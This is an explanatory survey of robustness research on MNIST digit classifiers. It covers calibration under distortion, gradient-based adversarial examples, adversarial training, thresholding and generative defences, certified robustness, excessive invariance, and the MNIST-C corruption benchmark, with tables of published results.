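- Dropout switches off random units and averages the results of many runs.
- Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a range of values for each weight instead of a single number, then averages over many random draws from those ranges.

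Accuracy fell for every method as the alteration grew, and the methods were hard to tell apart on accuracy alone. Ovadia and colleagues saw similar trends in a fully connected network with two hidden layers. The differences appeared in the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\big(p_k - [k = y]\big)^2$$

The bracket is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, and lower scores are better. If a network misreads a 4 as a 9, with probabilities of 0.99 for 9 and 0.01 for 4, its Brier score is 0.196. With probabilities of 0.5 for 9, 0.4 for 4 and 0.1 for a third digit, the network still misreads the 4 as a 9, but its score is 0.062.

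SVI had the lowest accuracy on unaltered digits but the best Brier score, by a wide margin, on strongly altered ones. It was generally less confident than the other methods, and its high-confidence predictions were more often right. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on the ordinary test set, but on altered digits almost every method except the plain network had a better Brier score. Temperature scaling applies a single $T$, chosen on upright and centred digits, to every image. It also can't correct errors, because dividing all ten scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

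The translation test is flawed at long distances. Ovadia and colleagues shifted the digits cyclically, so ink that left one side of the image reappeared on the other. A wide digit has only about four pixels of margin on each side, so a longer shift can cut it in two. People might misread a split digit too, so the loss of accuracy doesn't clearly show a weakness in the network. High confidence would still be a flaw, because the network should be uncertain about an unreadable image.

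The methods may rank differently on datasets other than MNIST. Ensembles did best overall on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and similar alterations. Ovadia and colleagues found SVI difficult to get working on larger datasets. Most of the benefit of an ensemble came from the first five networks.

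## Small pixel changes chosen to cause errors

Engstrom's search varied three numbers for each digit, an angle and two distances. A search that can alter every pixel separately varies 784, and it can make an ordinary network misread almost every MNIST digit while people still read most of them easily. There are too many combinations to try them all, but following the gradient of the loss works very well for pixel values, although it worked poorly for angle and position. Most of the experiments date from 2013 to 2020, so later methods may have improved on their best results.

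### Limits on the change

Pixel values in this work run from 0 to 1 (full ink). There are three common ways to measure the size of a change $\delta$:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. A limit of $\varepsilon = 0.3$ lets every pixel change by up to 0.3, or 76 of the 255 grey levels.
- The L2 norm is the total change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. A limit of 1.5 lets two pixels go all the way from background to ink, nine pixels change by 0.5, or all 784 change by about 0.05.
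- The L0 norm is the number of pixels that change, by any amount.

A classifier can do well under one limit and badly under another. Changing every pixel by 0.3 is within the per-pixel limit, but the change has an L2 size of 8.4, far above the L2 limit of 1.5.

### Following the gradient

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the problem and introduced the term "adversarial example". They looked for the smallest change that makes a network give a particular wrong answer $t$. In the notation of *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the search minimises

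$$c\,\lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + L(x', t)$$

over all images $x'$ with valid pixel values. The first term keeps $x'$ close to the original $x$, and the second is small when the network answers $t$. Repeating the search with different values of $c$ gives the closest $x'$ that still causes the error. There is no fixed limit, so the result is a distance and not an error rate. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, puts the lowest average distortion in these experiments at 0.062. The search was too slow to run on a whole training set.

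Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. The calculation that training uses to adjust the weights can also show how the loss responds to each pixel while the weights stay fixed. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

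A pixel with a large gradient changes by the same amount as one with a tiny gradient, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and a change smaller than the limit would have less effect.

The gradient describes the loss only near the original image. After a large step it may point elsewhere, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

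$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ limits each pixel's change from its original value to at most $\varepsilon$. The method increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and a random starting point within that limit.

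### Why many small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why such small changes can do so much damage. Suppose it tells two digits apart by whether the score $w\cdot x + b$ is positive. A change $\delta$ alters the score by $w\cdot\delta$. With each pixel limited to $\varepsilon$, the largest possible effect comes from moving each pixel in the direction given by the sign of its weight:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{784}\lvert w_i\rvert$$

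If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the score changes by 784 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.78. Each pixel contributes only about 0.001 on average, but all the contributions have the same sign. If the changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel. With all weights at 0.01 in size, the typical effect would be 0.1 × 0.01 × √784, or 0.028, which is 28 times smaller. A classifier can therefore remain accurate under random noise and still fail on a chosen change of the same size.

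The effect is somewhat smaller on MNIST if the altered image must keep valid pixel values, because a background pixel at 0 can only get brighter and an ink pixel at 1 can only get darker. If half the pixels can't change in the direction needed, the score changes by 0.39 instead of 0.78.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. For this classifier the single gradient step is exact, so no other change within the limit would cause more errors. The pattern of added light and dark pixels doesn't look like a 3 or a 7 to a person.

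### Error rates without a defence

Other classifiers did little better. The table gives their error rates on MNIST test digits altered by the fast gradient sign method with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, and their average confidence when wrong. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

| Classifier | Error rate | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, ten digits | 99.9% | 79.3% |
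| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout, trained with random changes of ±0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Average of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% | |
| Generative network (MP-DBM) | 97.5% | |
| Radial basis function network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Training with random noise barely helped, as expected from the linear argument, because random changes rarely resemble the one an attacker chooses. Averaging twelve networks did not help either. When the attack targeted only one of the twelve, the average still misclassified 87.9% of the digits, so a change that causes errors in one network usually causes errors in others trained on the same task. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that the same altered image often causes errors in networks with different designs or different training images. An attacker can therefore cause errors without knowing the target network's weights.

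The radial basis function network is the exception because each output is high only near one stored pattern and falls towards zero in every direction away from it. An unfamiliar image therefore gets a low score for every digit. The network still misread over half the altered digits, but a form-reading program could have used the low scores to send nearly all of them to a person. However, such units tolerate little variation in handwriting, and Goodfellow and colleagues couldn't train deeper networks of this kind well.

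Convolutional networks are also vulnerable. Mądry and colleagues trained one on ordinary digits, and it scored 99.2% on the test images but only 6.4% after a single gradient step altered those images with $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

### Where the linear account falls short

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for the same reason as linear classifiers, because their designers favour nearly linear units that are easy to train. Shared errors gave this some support. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network agreed with the maxout network in only 54.3% of such cases. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted.

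Most modern networks are linear only in pieces. Within a small region around an image, each score is a weighted sum of the pixels, but the weights change at the region's boundary. The linear argument assumes that the original and altered images lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that this basic assumption is false, and that a straight line in the gradient-sign direction crosses more boundaries than one in a random direction.

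That is a serious problem for the argument as an exact description of deep networks, but it matters less for the attack. The loss can rise steadily along a line even if its slope changes many times, and a single step cut the accuracy of Mądry's plain network to 6.4%. The problem matters more for defences, because a network can learn to resist a single step based on its local slope and still be vulnerable to a search that adjusts its direction as the slope changes.

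### Adversarial training

The obvious defence is to train on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the change to each image that raises the loss most, and the outer part searches for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low on the changed images. In practice, each round of training goes as follows.

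1. Take a batch of training digits and add a random change within the limit to each.
2. Run PGD against the network as it currently is.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered digits, with the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch. The old adversarial examples are now out of date, because the weights have changed.

The inner part has an exact solution for a linear classifier that separates two digits, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Ordinary training reduces $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m = y(w\cdot x + b)$ is the margin by which the answer is right. The worst change lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\sum_i\lvert w_i\rvert$, so adversarial training reduces $\log(1+e^{-m+\varepsilon\sum_i\lvert w_i\rvert})$. This favours weights whose absolute values have a small sum, but the effect fades once the margin is large. No such formula exists for deep networks, so the result depends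 on how well the search finds the worst change.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the single gradient step to find altered digits and gave them the same weight as ordinary digits in training. A maxout network's error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on altered digits and from 0.94% to 0.84% on ordinary digits. A larger version averaged 0.78% on ordinary digits. But the 17.9% was measured with the same kind of attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that, when $\varepsilon$ is large, networks trained on single-step examples overfit to them and have no resistance to PGD, so the real protection was probably much weaker.

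Training against PGD worked far better. Mądry's network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. These are its accuracies with $\varepsilon = 0.3$:

| Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| One gradient step | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of 20 random starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 random starts | 89.3% |
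| The same search against a separately trained copy | 95.7% |

More searching finds more errors, as with rotation. Forty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.4, but its allowed range is 0.6 wide, which may be one reason 40 steps miss some errors. Any attack gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might exist. To check for one, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on a few images. The runs ended at different altered images but with very similar losses. The researchers took this as evidence that no gradient-based method would do much better. It doesn't rule out methods that work without gradients.

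Network size also mattered. A small network that could learn ordinary digits gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD, because it lacked the capacity to separate the digits along with all their altered versions.

The protection also ends abruptly at the limit used in training, so the network has not learned to ignore small changes in general. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, trained the same design with several limits. With training at 0.3, accuracy was 92% for changes up to 0.3 and 7% for changes up to 0.4. With training at 0.2, accuracy was 6% for changes up to 0.3.

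### Thresholds that suit MNIST

Mądry and colleagues looked at their network's weights and found one reason for its success. Only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter multiplies each pixel by a constant, subtracts another constant and sets negative results to zero, so it erases every pixel below a threshold rather than detecting strokes.

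MNIST is unusually well suited to thresholding because nearly all its pixels are close to 0 or 1. An attack with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ can raise a background pixel from 0 to at most 0.3 and lower a full-ink pixel from 1 to no less than 0.7. A hard threshold at 0.5 restores these pixels to 0 and 1. Only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, mostly at the edges of strokes, can cross the threshold. The filters in Mądry's network are softer because they let changes above the threshold through, but they also remove faint marks in the background.

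Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, focused their criticism on this. They compared Mądry's network with a plain convolutional network, one that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They ran many attacks on each and counted a digit as correct only if every attack failed. The numbers in brackets are the median size of the smallest change that caused an error.

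| Classifier | Unaltered | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | 99.1% | 0% (0.08) | 8% (1.1) | 19% (9) |
| Convolutional with rounding | 98.5% | 64% (0.34) | 3% (0.9) | 38% (11) |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 22% (0.19) | 53% (1.5) | 34% (10) |
| Mądry's network | 98.8% | 88% (0.34) | 35% (1.4) | 0% (4) |

Rounding alone raised accuracy under the first limit from 0% to 64%, with no adversarial training. Schott and colleagues said that Mądry's network performed "not much better than simple input binarization". The two networks did have the same median change, 0.34, but at 0.3 the error rate was 36% with rounding and 12% for Mądry's network, so adversarial training did more than rounding alone. Mądry and colleagues also tried building thresholds into a network by hand, and PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. They don't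 describe those networks in enough detail to show why Schott's rounding worked so much better.

Thresholds are a weak defense under the other two limits. An attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount can push each of them across any threshold. Changing four pixels was enough to fool Mądry's network on half of the test digits, compared with nine for a plain network. Under the L2 limit, rounding helps the attacker, because changing a background pixel by 0.5 has the same effect as adding a full pixel of ink. A limit of 1.5 allows nine such changes, and the network that rounds its input had the lowest accuracy in the L2 column.

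Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy for L2 changes as large as 4.5. They measured it with PGD, which relies on gradients, but the network's thresholds leave many pixels with a gradient of zero, so PGD has little information to use. Schott and colleagues used the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, using only the network's predicted digits. This reduced the median change needed to cause an error from over 5 to 1.4.

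### Comparing a digit with ten generated ones

Schott and colleagues proposed a different design, called analysis by synthesis (ABS), which trains ten models, each to draw one digit. ABS classifies an image as the digit whose model can best reproduce it, whereas ordinary classifiers learn which features separate the digits.

Each digit $y$ has its own generator $G_y$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. To classify an image $x$, the program looks for the best $z$ for each digit and calculates

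$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z\left[-K(z) - \frac{\lVert G_y(z) - x\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] + C$$

The second term in the brackets measures how far the drawing is from the image, $K(z)$ penalises unusual settings of the generator, and $\sigma$ and $C$ are constants. The search for $z$ tries 8,000 random points for each digit, then improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. The classifier outputs the digit with the highest score.

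This design limits how much a small change to the image can affect the scores. If the image moves by an L2 distance of 0.5, its distance to any fixed drawing changes by at most 0.5. From this, Schott and colleagues calculated that, on average, a test digit can move by at least 0.69 in any direction before the answer changes. The calculation assumes that the program always finds the best drawing, which they believe it nearly always does.

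ABS scored 99.0% on unaltered digits, 80% under the L2 limit of 1.5, 78% when 12 pixels could change, and only 8% under the L-infinity limit of 0.3. Binary ABS, a version that also rounds the pixels, scored 77% under the L-infinity limit and 82% when 12 pixels could change, but only 39% under the L2 limit. No model did best under all three limits, and the high L-infinity score again came from rounding.

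The changes that did fool ABS often looked meaningful, such as those that made a digit look halfway between a 4 and a 9. ABS gave no confident answer for images of random noise, while both the plain network and Mądry's could assign a digit more than 90% probability when shown an unrecognisable pattern. The ability to generate digits doesn't alone explain the improvement, because MP-DBM, the generative network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested, misread 97.5% of its altered digits.

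Gradients are hard to compute through ABS's search for drawings, and many earlier defences had seemed strong only because attacks couldn't get useful gradients from them. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give ABS an unfair advantage, and they built an attack for it that moves an image step by step towards the best drawing of a different digit. They also released the model for others to test. Tramèr and colleagues later let an attack change 25 pixels, about twice the earlier number. ABS scored 43% and Binary ABS 63%, against 0% for Mądry's network, so both kept their advantage over that network when the number of changed pixels was limited. However, Tramèr and colleagues used an attack that Schott and colleagues had designed, and took their L-infinity figures for both ABS models from the original paper. Schott and colleagues also got only 54% from a first version on CIFAR-10,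 so the design may not work as well on harder images.

### Certified accuracy

A certified defence replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no change within the limit alters the answer. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the classifier gets right and for which the proof succeeds. It gives a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper one:

$$A_{\text{certified}} \le A_{\text{worst}} \le A_{\text{attack}}$$

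Randomised smoothing can provide such a proof for any network $f$, whatever its design. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the image many times, runs $f$ on each noisy copy and gives the most common answer. The noise at each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $p$ is the probability that $f$ classifies a noisy copy correctly, and $p$ is above one half, then the smoothed answer stays correct for every change with an L2 size below

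$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a digit that $f$ gets right in 90% of noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.64, and one that it gets right in 99% has a radius of 1.16. At 50% the radius is zero. The guarantee is possible because a small move of the image only slightly changes which noisy copies are likely, so the probability can't drop suddenly.

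The exact value of $p$ is unknown, so a program estimates it by counting and uses a cautious lower value. If all of 1,000 noisy copies are classified correctly, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, not certainty, and a larger radius requires more copies.

More noise gives larger radii but makes digits harder to read. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) addresses this trade-off by adjusting training to how well the network reads each image's noisy copies. If the network misreads some copies, the method trains only on the easier ones, since forcing the network to learn the rest could make it less accurate on other images. If the network reads every copy correctly, the method searches nearby for more harmful noise. The paper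 reports larger certified radii than earlier methods on several image collections, including MNIST.

An L2 certificate guarantees little against changes spread over the whole image. A radius of 1.5 covers a change of only 0.05 in every pixel, and covering 0.3 in every pixel would take a radius of 8.4. To certify accuracy under a per-pixel limit, other methods calculate the range of values each unit of a network can take. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% for changes of up to $\varepsilon = 0.4$ per pixel.

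### When the change alters the digit

All these figures rest on the assumption that people would still read the original digit. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that people would at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, because ink and background remain easy to tell apart. This holds for their altered images, where the added pattern looks like noise. Tramèr and colleagues instead designed changes to make people see a different digit.

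Their program took a test digit and looked for a similar training image of another digit, trying small rotations, moves and size changes to improve the match. It then changed each pixel's value towards that image's as far as the limit allowed. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a missing stroke can appear at 30% grey and an unwanted one can fade to 70%. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the values are 40% and 60%, so the two strokes are closer in darkness. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then read a mixture of altered and ordinary digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of readers agreed on the new digit.

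| Limit | Program's changes that succeeded | Handmade changes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| L0 (about 26 pixels on average) | 55% | |

A classifier should change its answer for these images. The next table shows how often four classifiers gave the new reading when the program's changes succeeded.

| Classifier | L-infinity, 0.3 | L-infinity, 0.4 | L0 |
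|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (ResNet-18) | 33% | 51% | 80% |
| Mądry's network | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| ABS | 14% | 18% | 58% |
| Binary ABS | 0% | 8% | 47% |

The undefended network did badly under the L-infinity limits, and the defended ones did worse. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. Binary ABS rounds pixels at 0.5, which protects it from harmful noise but also erases a stroke at 30% grey and restores one at 70%, so the model receives almost exactly the original image instead of the new digit. The percentages are based on few images, since only 21 of the 100 changes at 0.3 met the 70% standard, but the defended models did worse than the undefended one in all three columns.

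At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a classifier that always gave the answer most people give could score at most 79%. For 21 of 100 test digits, a change within this limit makes most people read a different digit. The classifier would change its answer too, and the usual formula would count that as an error. With only 100 digits, the true maximum might be anywhere from 70% to 86%, and a better search for such changes could only lower it. Mądry's network scored 89%. Some of that score must come from keeping the original answer when most people see a different digit, so a higher score at this limit would not mean that the network reads digits better.

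At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ the conflict is much greater. Zhang's certified network kept the original answer for 96% of the program's altered images, as expected from the proof, but it agreed with human readers on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade images. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, and for most of the handmade images the right answer had changed.

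A network can learn such excessive invariance without losing accuracy on MNIST, because the digits are centred and tidy and neither the training nor the test set contains images like Tramèr's altered ones. Crude features can therefore predict the label and also stay nearly the same when the image changes a lot. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as an example. A high count is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and a change of 0.4 per pixel barely affects the count, but an image with many bright pixels isn't necessarily an 8.

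A smaller limit reduces the problem without removing it. Even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the digits. A perfect measure would place every 3 closer to any other 3 than to any 5, so one stored example of each digit would be enough to classify the rest. The researchers had some success combining adversarial training with small rotations and shifts, which makes crude features less reliable. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

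## Fifteen kinds of image corruption: the MNIST-C experiments

Most damage to images of digits is accidental. Noise, glare and camera movement affect a digit the same way regardless of which program reads it. Mu and Gilmer (2019) tested classifiers on this kind of damage in *MNIST-C* by applying 15 corruptions to the MNIST test digits. They modelled the collection on ImageNet-C, a test Hendrycks and Dietterich had built from photographs, and adapted seven of its corruptions.

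Mu and Gilmer started with 31 corruptions from earlier research. For each one, they looked for a severity that made convolutional networks less accurate but left the digit readable. They then trained networks on many mixtures of the 31, and avoided keeping more than one corruption with much the same effect on the networks. They also wanted corruptions that could plausibly occur in use, through the camera, the surroundings or marks on the digit. Fog and spatter fit this better than edge detection, which is a software filter. The data release, *MNIST-C* (2019), includes the 16 rejected corruptions in a separate file.

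### A plain network on each corruption

The table gives the accuracy of a simple convolutional network trained only on ordinary MNIST digits.

| Corruption | Effect on the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.22% |
| Shot noise | Adds random noise of a kind that cameras produce | 98.26% |
| Dotted line | Draws a dotted line at a random angle | 98.09% |
| Spatter | Covers small areas with random blotches | 97.76% |
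| Shear | Slants the digit | 97.68% |
| Brightness | Brightens the whole image | 97.32% |
| Scale | Resizes the digit | 96.01% |
| Impulse noise | Turns scattered pixels black or white | 95.20% |
| Glass blur | Shuffles nearby pixels, like frosted glass | 94.01% |
| Rotation | Turns the digit | 93.73% |
| Motion blur | Smears the digit in a random direction | 93.67% |
| Zigzag | Draws a zigzag at a random angle | 91.79% |
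| Fog | Adds uneven haze | 91.68% |
| Stripe | Inverts a vertical stripe through the middle | 91.47% |
| Canny edges | Replaces the digit with its detected edges | 67.17% |
| Translation | Moves the digit | 56.33% |

The published mean accuracy of 91.21% includes the unaltered digits. Mean accuracy on the 15 corruptions alone is 90.68%, so the error rate is 9.3%, about twelve times the 0.78% on unaltered digits. Translation and Canny edges account for 55% of that error. The network averages 95.1% on the other 13 corruptions, and five of those lower its accuracy by less than two percentage points each.

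The low score for translation fits the earlier evidence on moved digits, though the score also depends on how far the digits move, which Mu and Gilmer don't state. Edge detection keeps the digit in place but replaces each solid stroke with a thin outline, and the training images contain no digits drawn that way.

### Networks built to resist adversarial examples

Mu and Gilmer ran the same test on five models that other researchers had proposed, most of them as defences against adversarial examples. Three are convolutional networks with adversarial training. One of these, design A in the next table, was trained against PGD. The other two share a different design, B, with one trained against PGD and the other against altered digits produced by a generative adversarial network (GAN). The last two models are a capsule network, whose units work in small groups, and ABS, which compares an image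 with a generated drawing of each digit.

| Corruption | Plain | ABS | Capsule | PGD, design A | PGD, design B | GAN, design B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.22% | 98.99% | 99.39% | 98.40% | 98.45% | 98.93% |
| Impulse noise | 95.20% | 97.10% | 85.45% | 57.47% | 55.72% | 50.26% |
| Brightness | 97.32% | 98.08% | 19.67% | 44.64% | 10.36% | 31.03% |
| Stripe | 91.47% | 24.39% | 30.30% | 62.54% | 80.20% | 76.31% |
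| Fog | 91.68% | 52.14% | 16.31% | 65.21% | 50.08% | 62.31% |
| Zigzag | 91.79% | 96.19% | 83.83% | 70.09% | 76.00% | 82.07% |
| Canny edges | 67.17% | 62.81% | 78.47% | 79.76% | 80.54% | 82.62% |
| Translation | 56.33% | 50.24% | 63.73% | 53.75% | 60.36% | 58.88% |
| Published mean | 91.21% | 82.46% | 77.60% | 80.06% | 78.86% | 81.14% |

The plain network has the highest average accuracy by almost nine points, and the adversarially trained networks make 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors. But the plain network is the most accurate of the six on only four corruptions: motion blur, rotation, stripe and fog. Its average is highest because each of the other networks scores below 60% on at least two corruptions where the plain network scores over 90%.

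Design B trained against PGD had the worst result, with 10.36% accuracy on brightness, about what random guessing would give. Mu and Gilmer connect such failures to the thresholds that adversarial training can produce on MNIST. These thresholds remove small changes to the background but not large ones. Suppose brightening raises the background from 0 to 0.6 while the ink stays at 1. A threshold at 0.5 then turns the whole image into ink, and the digit disappears. Without a threshold, the strokes would still be 0.4 brighter than the background.

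The results for individual corruptions fit this explanation. Impulse noise, brightness, stripe, fog and zigzag all put bright pixels where the background should be black, and they account for nearly all of the gap. On the other ten corruptions, the adversarially trained networks average 88.3%, 89.1% and 89.7%, compared with 89.3% for the plain network. This grouping is only suggestive, because it was chosen after seeing the results and because large gains on one of the ten, Canny edges, offset smaller losses on others.

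Thresholds from adversarial training can't explain all the low scores, because the capsule network had no such training and still scored below 20% on both brightness and fog. Some of the lost accuracy could also come from the designs themselves, since Mu and Gilmer didn't test design A or design B after ordinary training. The two versions of design B differ by 21 points on brightness, so the kind of adversarial training seems to matter, unless repeated runs of the same method vary that much.

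The poor results have exceptions. All three adversarially trained networks beat the plain one on Canny edges, by 13 to 15 points. An edge image contains only black and white, so a threshold would leave it intact. That would explain why these networks did no worse than the plain one, but not why they did better. ABS was the most accurate model on impulse noise, brightness, dotted lines and zigzags, but the least accurate on seven other corruptions, and it did worst on the stripe. Perhaps none of its ten generators can draw a partly inverted digit, so the closest drawing depends on the stripe as much as on the digit.

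Mu and Gilmer conclude that methods for resisting small, deliberately chosen changes need testing on a broader set of alterations. They don't claim that adversarial training always lowers accuracy on corrupted images. Earlier research had found that it greatly improved accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, whose pixels aren't concentrated near black and white.

### Relative corruption error

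Mean accuracy depends partly on how well a model reads unaltered digits. Mu and Gilmer therefore also report relative corruption error, a measure from ImageNet-C that compares the error a corruption adds to a model $f$ with the error it adds to a baseline $b$:

$$\text{relative CE}(f, c) = \frac{E_f(c) - E_f(0)}{E_b(c) - E_b(0)}$$

Here $E_f(c)$ is the model's error rate under corruption $c$, and $E_f(0)$ is its error rate on unaltered digits. $E_b$ is the error rate of the baseline, the plain network. The brightness corruption raises design A's error rate by 53.76 points, from 1.60% to 55.36%, and the plain network's by 1.90 points, from 0.78% to 2.68%. Design A's relative corruption error for brightness is therefore 53.76 / 1.90, or 28.3.

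Averaging this ratio over the 15 corruptions gives the relative mean corruption error, which is 100% for the plain network by definition. Design A scores 449%. Design B scores 579% after training against PGD and 497% after training against the GAN. The capsule network scores 531%, and ABS scores 234%.

These numbers look far worse than the accuracies, mainly because of the denominator. Brightness hardly affects the plain network, so any model that fails on it gets an enormous ratio. That one corruption accounts for 42% of design A's total, and without it the score would be 279%. Translation lowers the plain network's accuracy by 42.89 points, so even a model that guessed at random would have a ratio of only about 2 there.

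The two summaries can therefore rank models differently. The capsule network has the lowest mean accuracy, but design B trained against PGD has the highest relative error. ABS is only 1.3 points more accurate on average than design B trained against the GAN, but its relative error is less than half as large, partly because it performs so well on the brightness corruption.

### Training on the other corruptions

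To see whether training on corrupted digits helps, Mu and Gilmer continued training the plain network on one of three sets: the tested corruption alone, all 31 corruptions, or the 30 other than the tested one. The third set shows whether training on many corruptions helps with a new one. The table gives some of the results.

| Tested on | No corrupted training | Other 30 | All 31 | Tested one only |
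|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 56.33% | 87.39% | 96.88% | 99.07% |
| Canny edges | 67.17% | 73.98% | 95.72% | 99.11% |
| Fog | 91.68% | 96.57% | 96.38% | 99.29% |
| Dotted line | 98.09% | 98.81% | 98.82% | 99.27% |
| Brightness | 97.32% | 94.99% | 97.75% | 99.33% |
| Scale | 96.01% | 85.40% | 97.54% | 99.39% |
| Stripe | 91.47% | 75.36% | 98.21% | 99.28% |
| Published mean | 91.21% | 92.58% | 97.60% | 99.15% |

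A network trained on the tested corruption classifies it almost as accurately as ordinary digits, but training on the other 30 corruptions raises the published mean accuracy by only 1.4 points. Accuracy improved on nine of the 15 corruptions and fell on six. It rose 31 points on translation but fell 11 on scale and 16 on stripe. The gain on translation accounts for the whole increase in the mean, since average accuracy on the other 14 corruptions fell from 93.13% to 92.49%.

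Mu and Gilmer don't explain the individual changes in accuracy, but the list of 31 corruptions suggests some possible reasons. The others include rotation, scaling, shear and a transform that distorts each patch of the image separately. These put strokes in unfamiliar places, which may have prepared the network for translation. The loss in accuracy on the stripe corruption may be related to another corruption that inverts the whole image. A network that has learned to read both white-on-black and black-on-white digits could have trouble when one image contains both.

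Leaving the tested corruption out of the training made practically no difference for dotted lines and fog. The 31 corruptions include zigzags and plain lines, so a network that has never trained on dotted lines has still trained on digits with lines drawn across them. How much the other corruptions help therefore depends on how closely one of them resembles the new one. Mu and Gilmer chose the 15 partly to avoid such overlap, which makes the test harder than it would be with a random selection. Their text gives slightly lower averages for this trial, 90.4% before the extra training and 91.7% after. These may cover all 31 corruptions, in which case the small gain isn't limited to the 15.

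They also warn that a score on MNIST-C loses its meaning once a model has trained on the same corruptions. The 97.60% reached after training on all 31 measures how well a network handles corruptions it has trained on, and reporting it as robustness to new ones would exaggerate the model's ability.

### Whether people can read the digits

Mu and Gilmer checked by eye that the corrupted digits remained readable. They printed random samples of the plain network's errors and judged that most were easy for a person to read. They didn't count how many digits were ambiguous or ask other people to read the digits, although they describe a large gap between network and human performance. MNIST-C therefore lacks the human comparison that NIST's staff asked for in 1992.

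The training trial provides some indirect evidence that people can read the corrupted digits. After training on a single corruption, the network scored at least 98.58% on each of the 15, so none of them destroyed the information that identifies most digits. However, the network might have learned to use traces that a person would overlook.

A network's accuracy on corrupted images doesn't show how hard those images are for people. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) compared networks with 15 people on a different set of distorted images. The people were much more accurate, even after the networks had trained on distorted images. Blur reduced human accuracy faster than noise did, and the reverse was true for networks. If two corruptions lower a network's accuracy equally, one may still be easy for people and the other hard.

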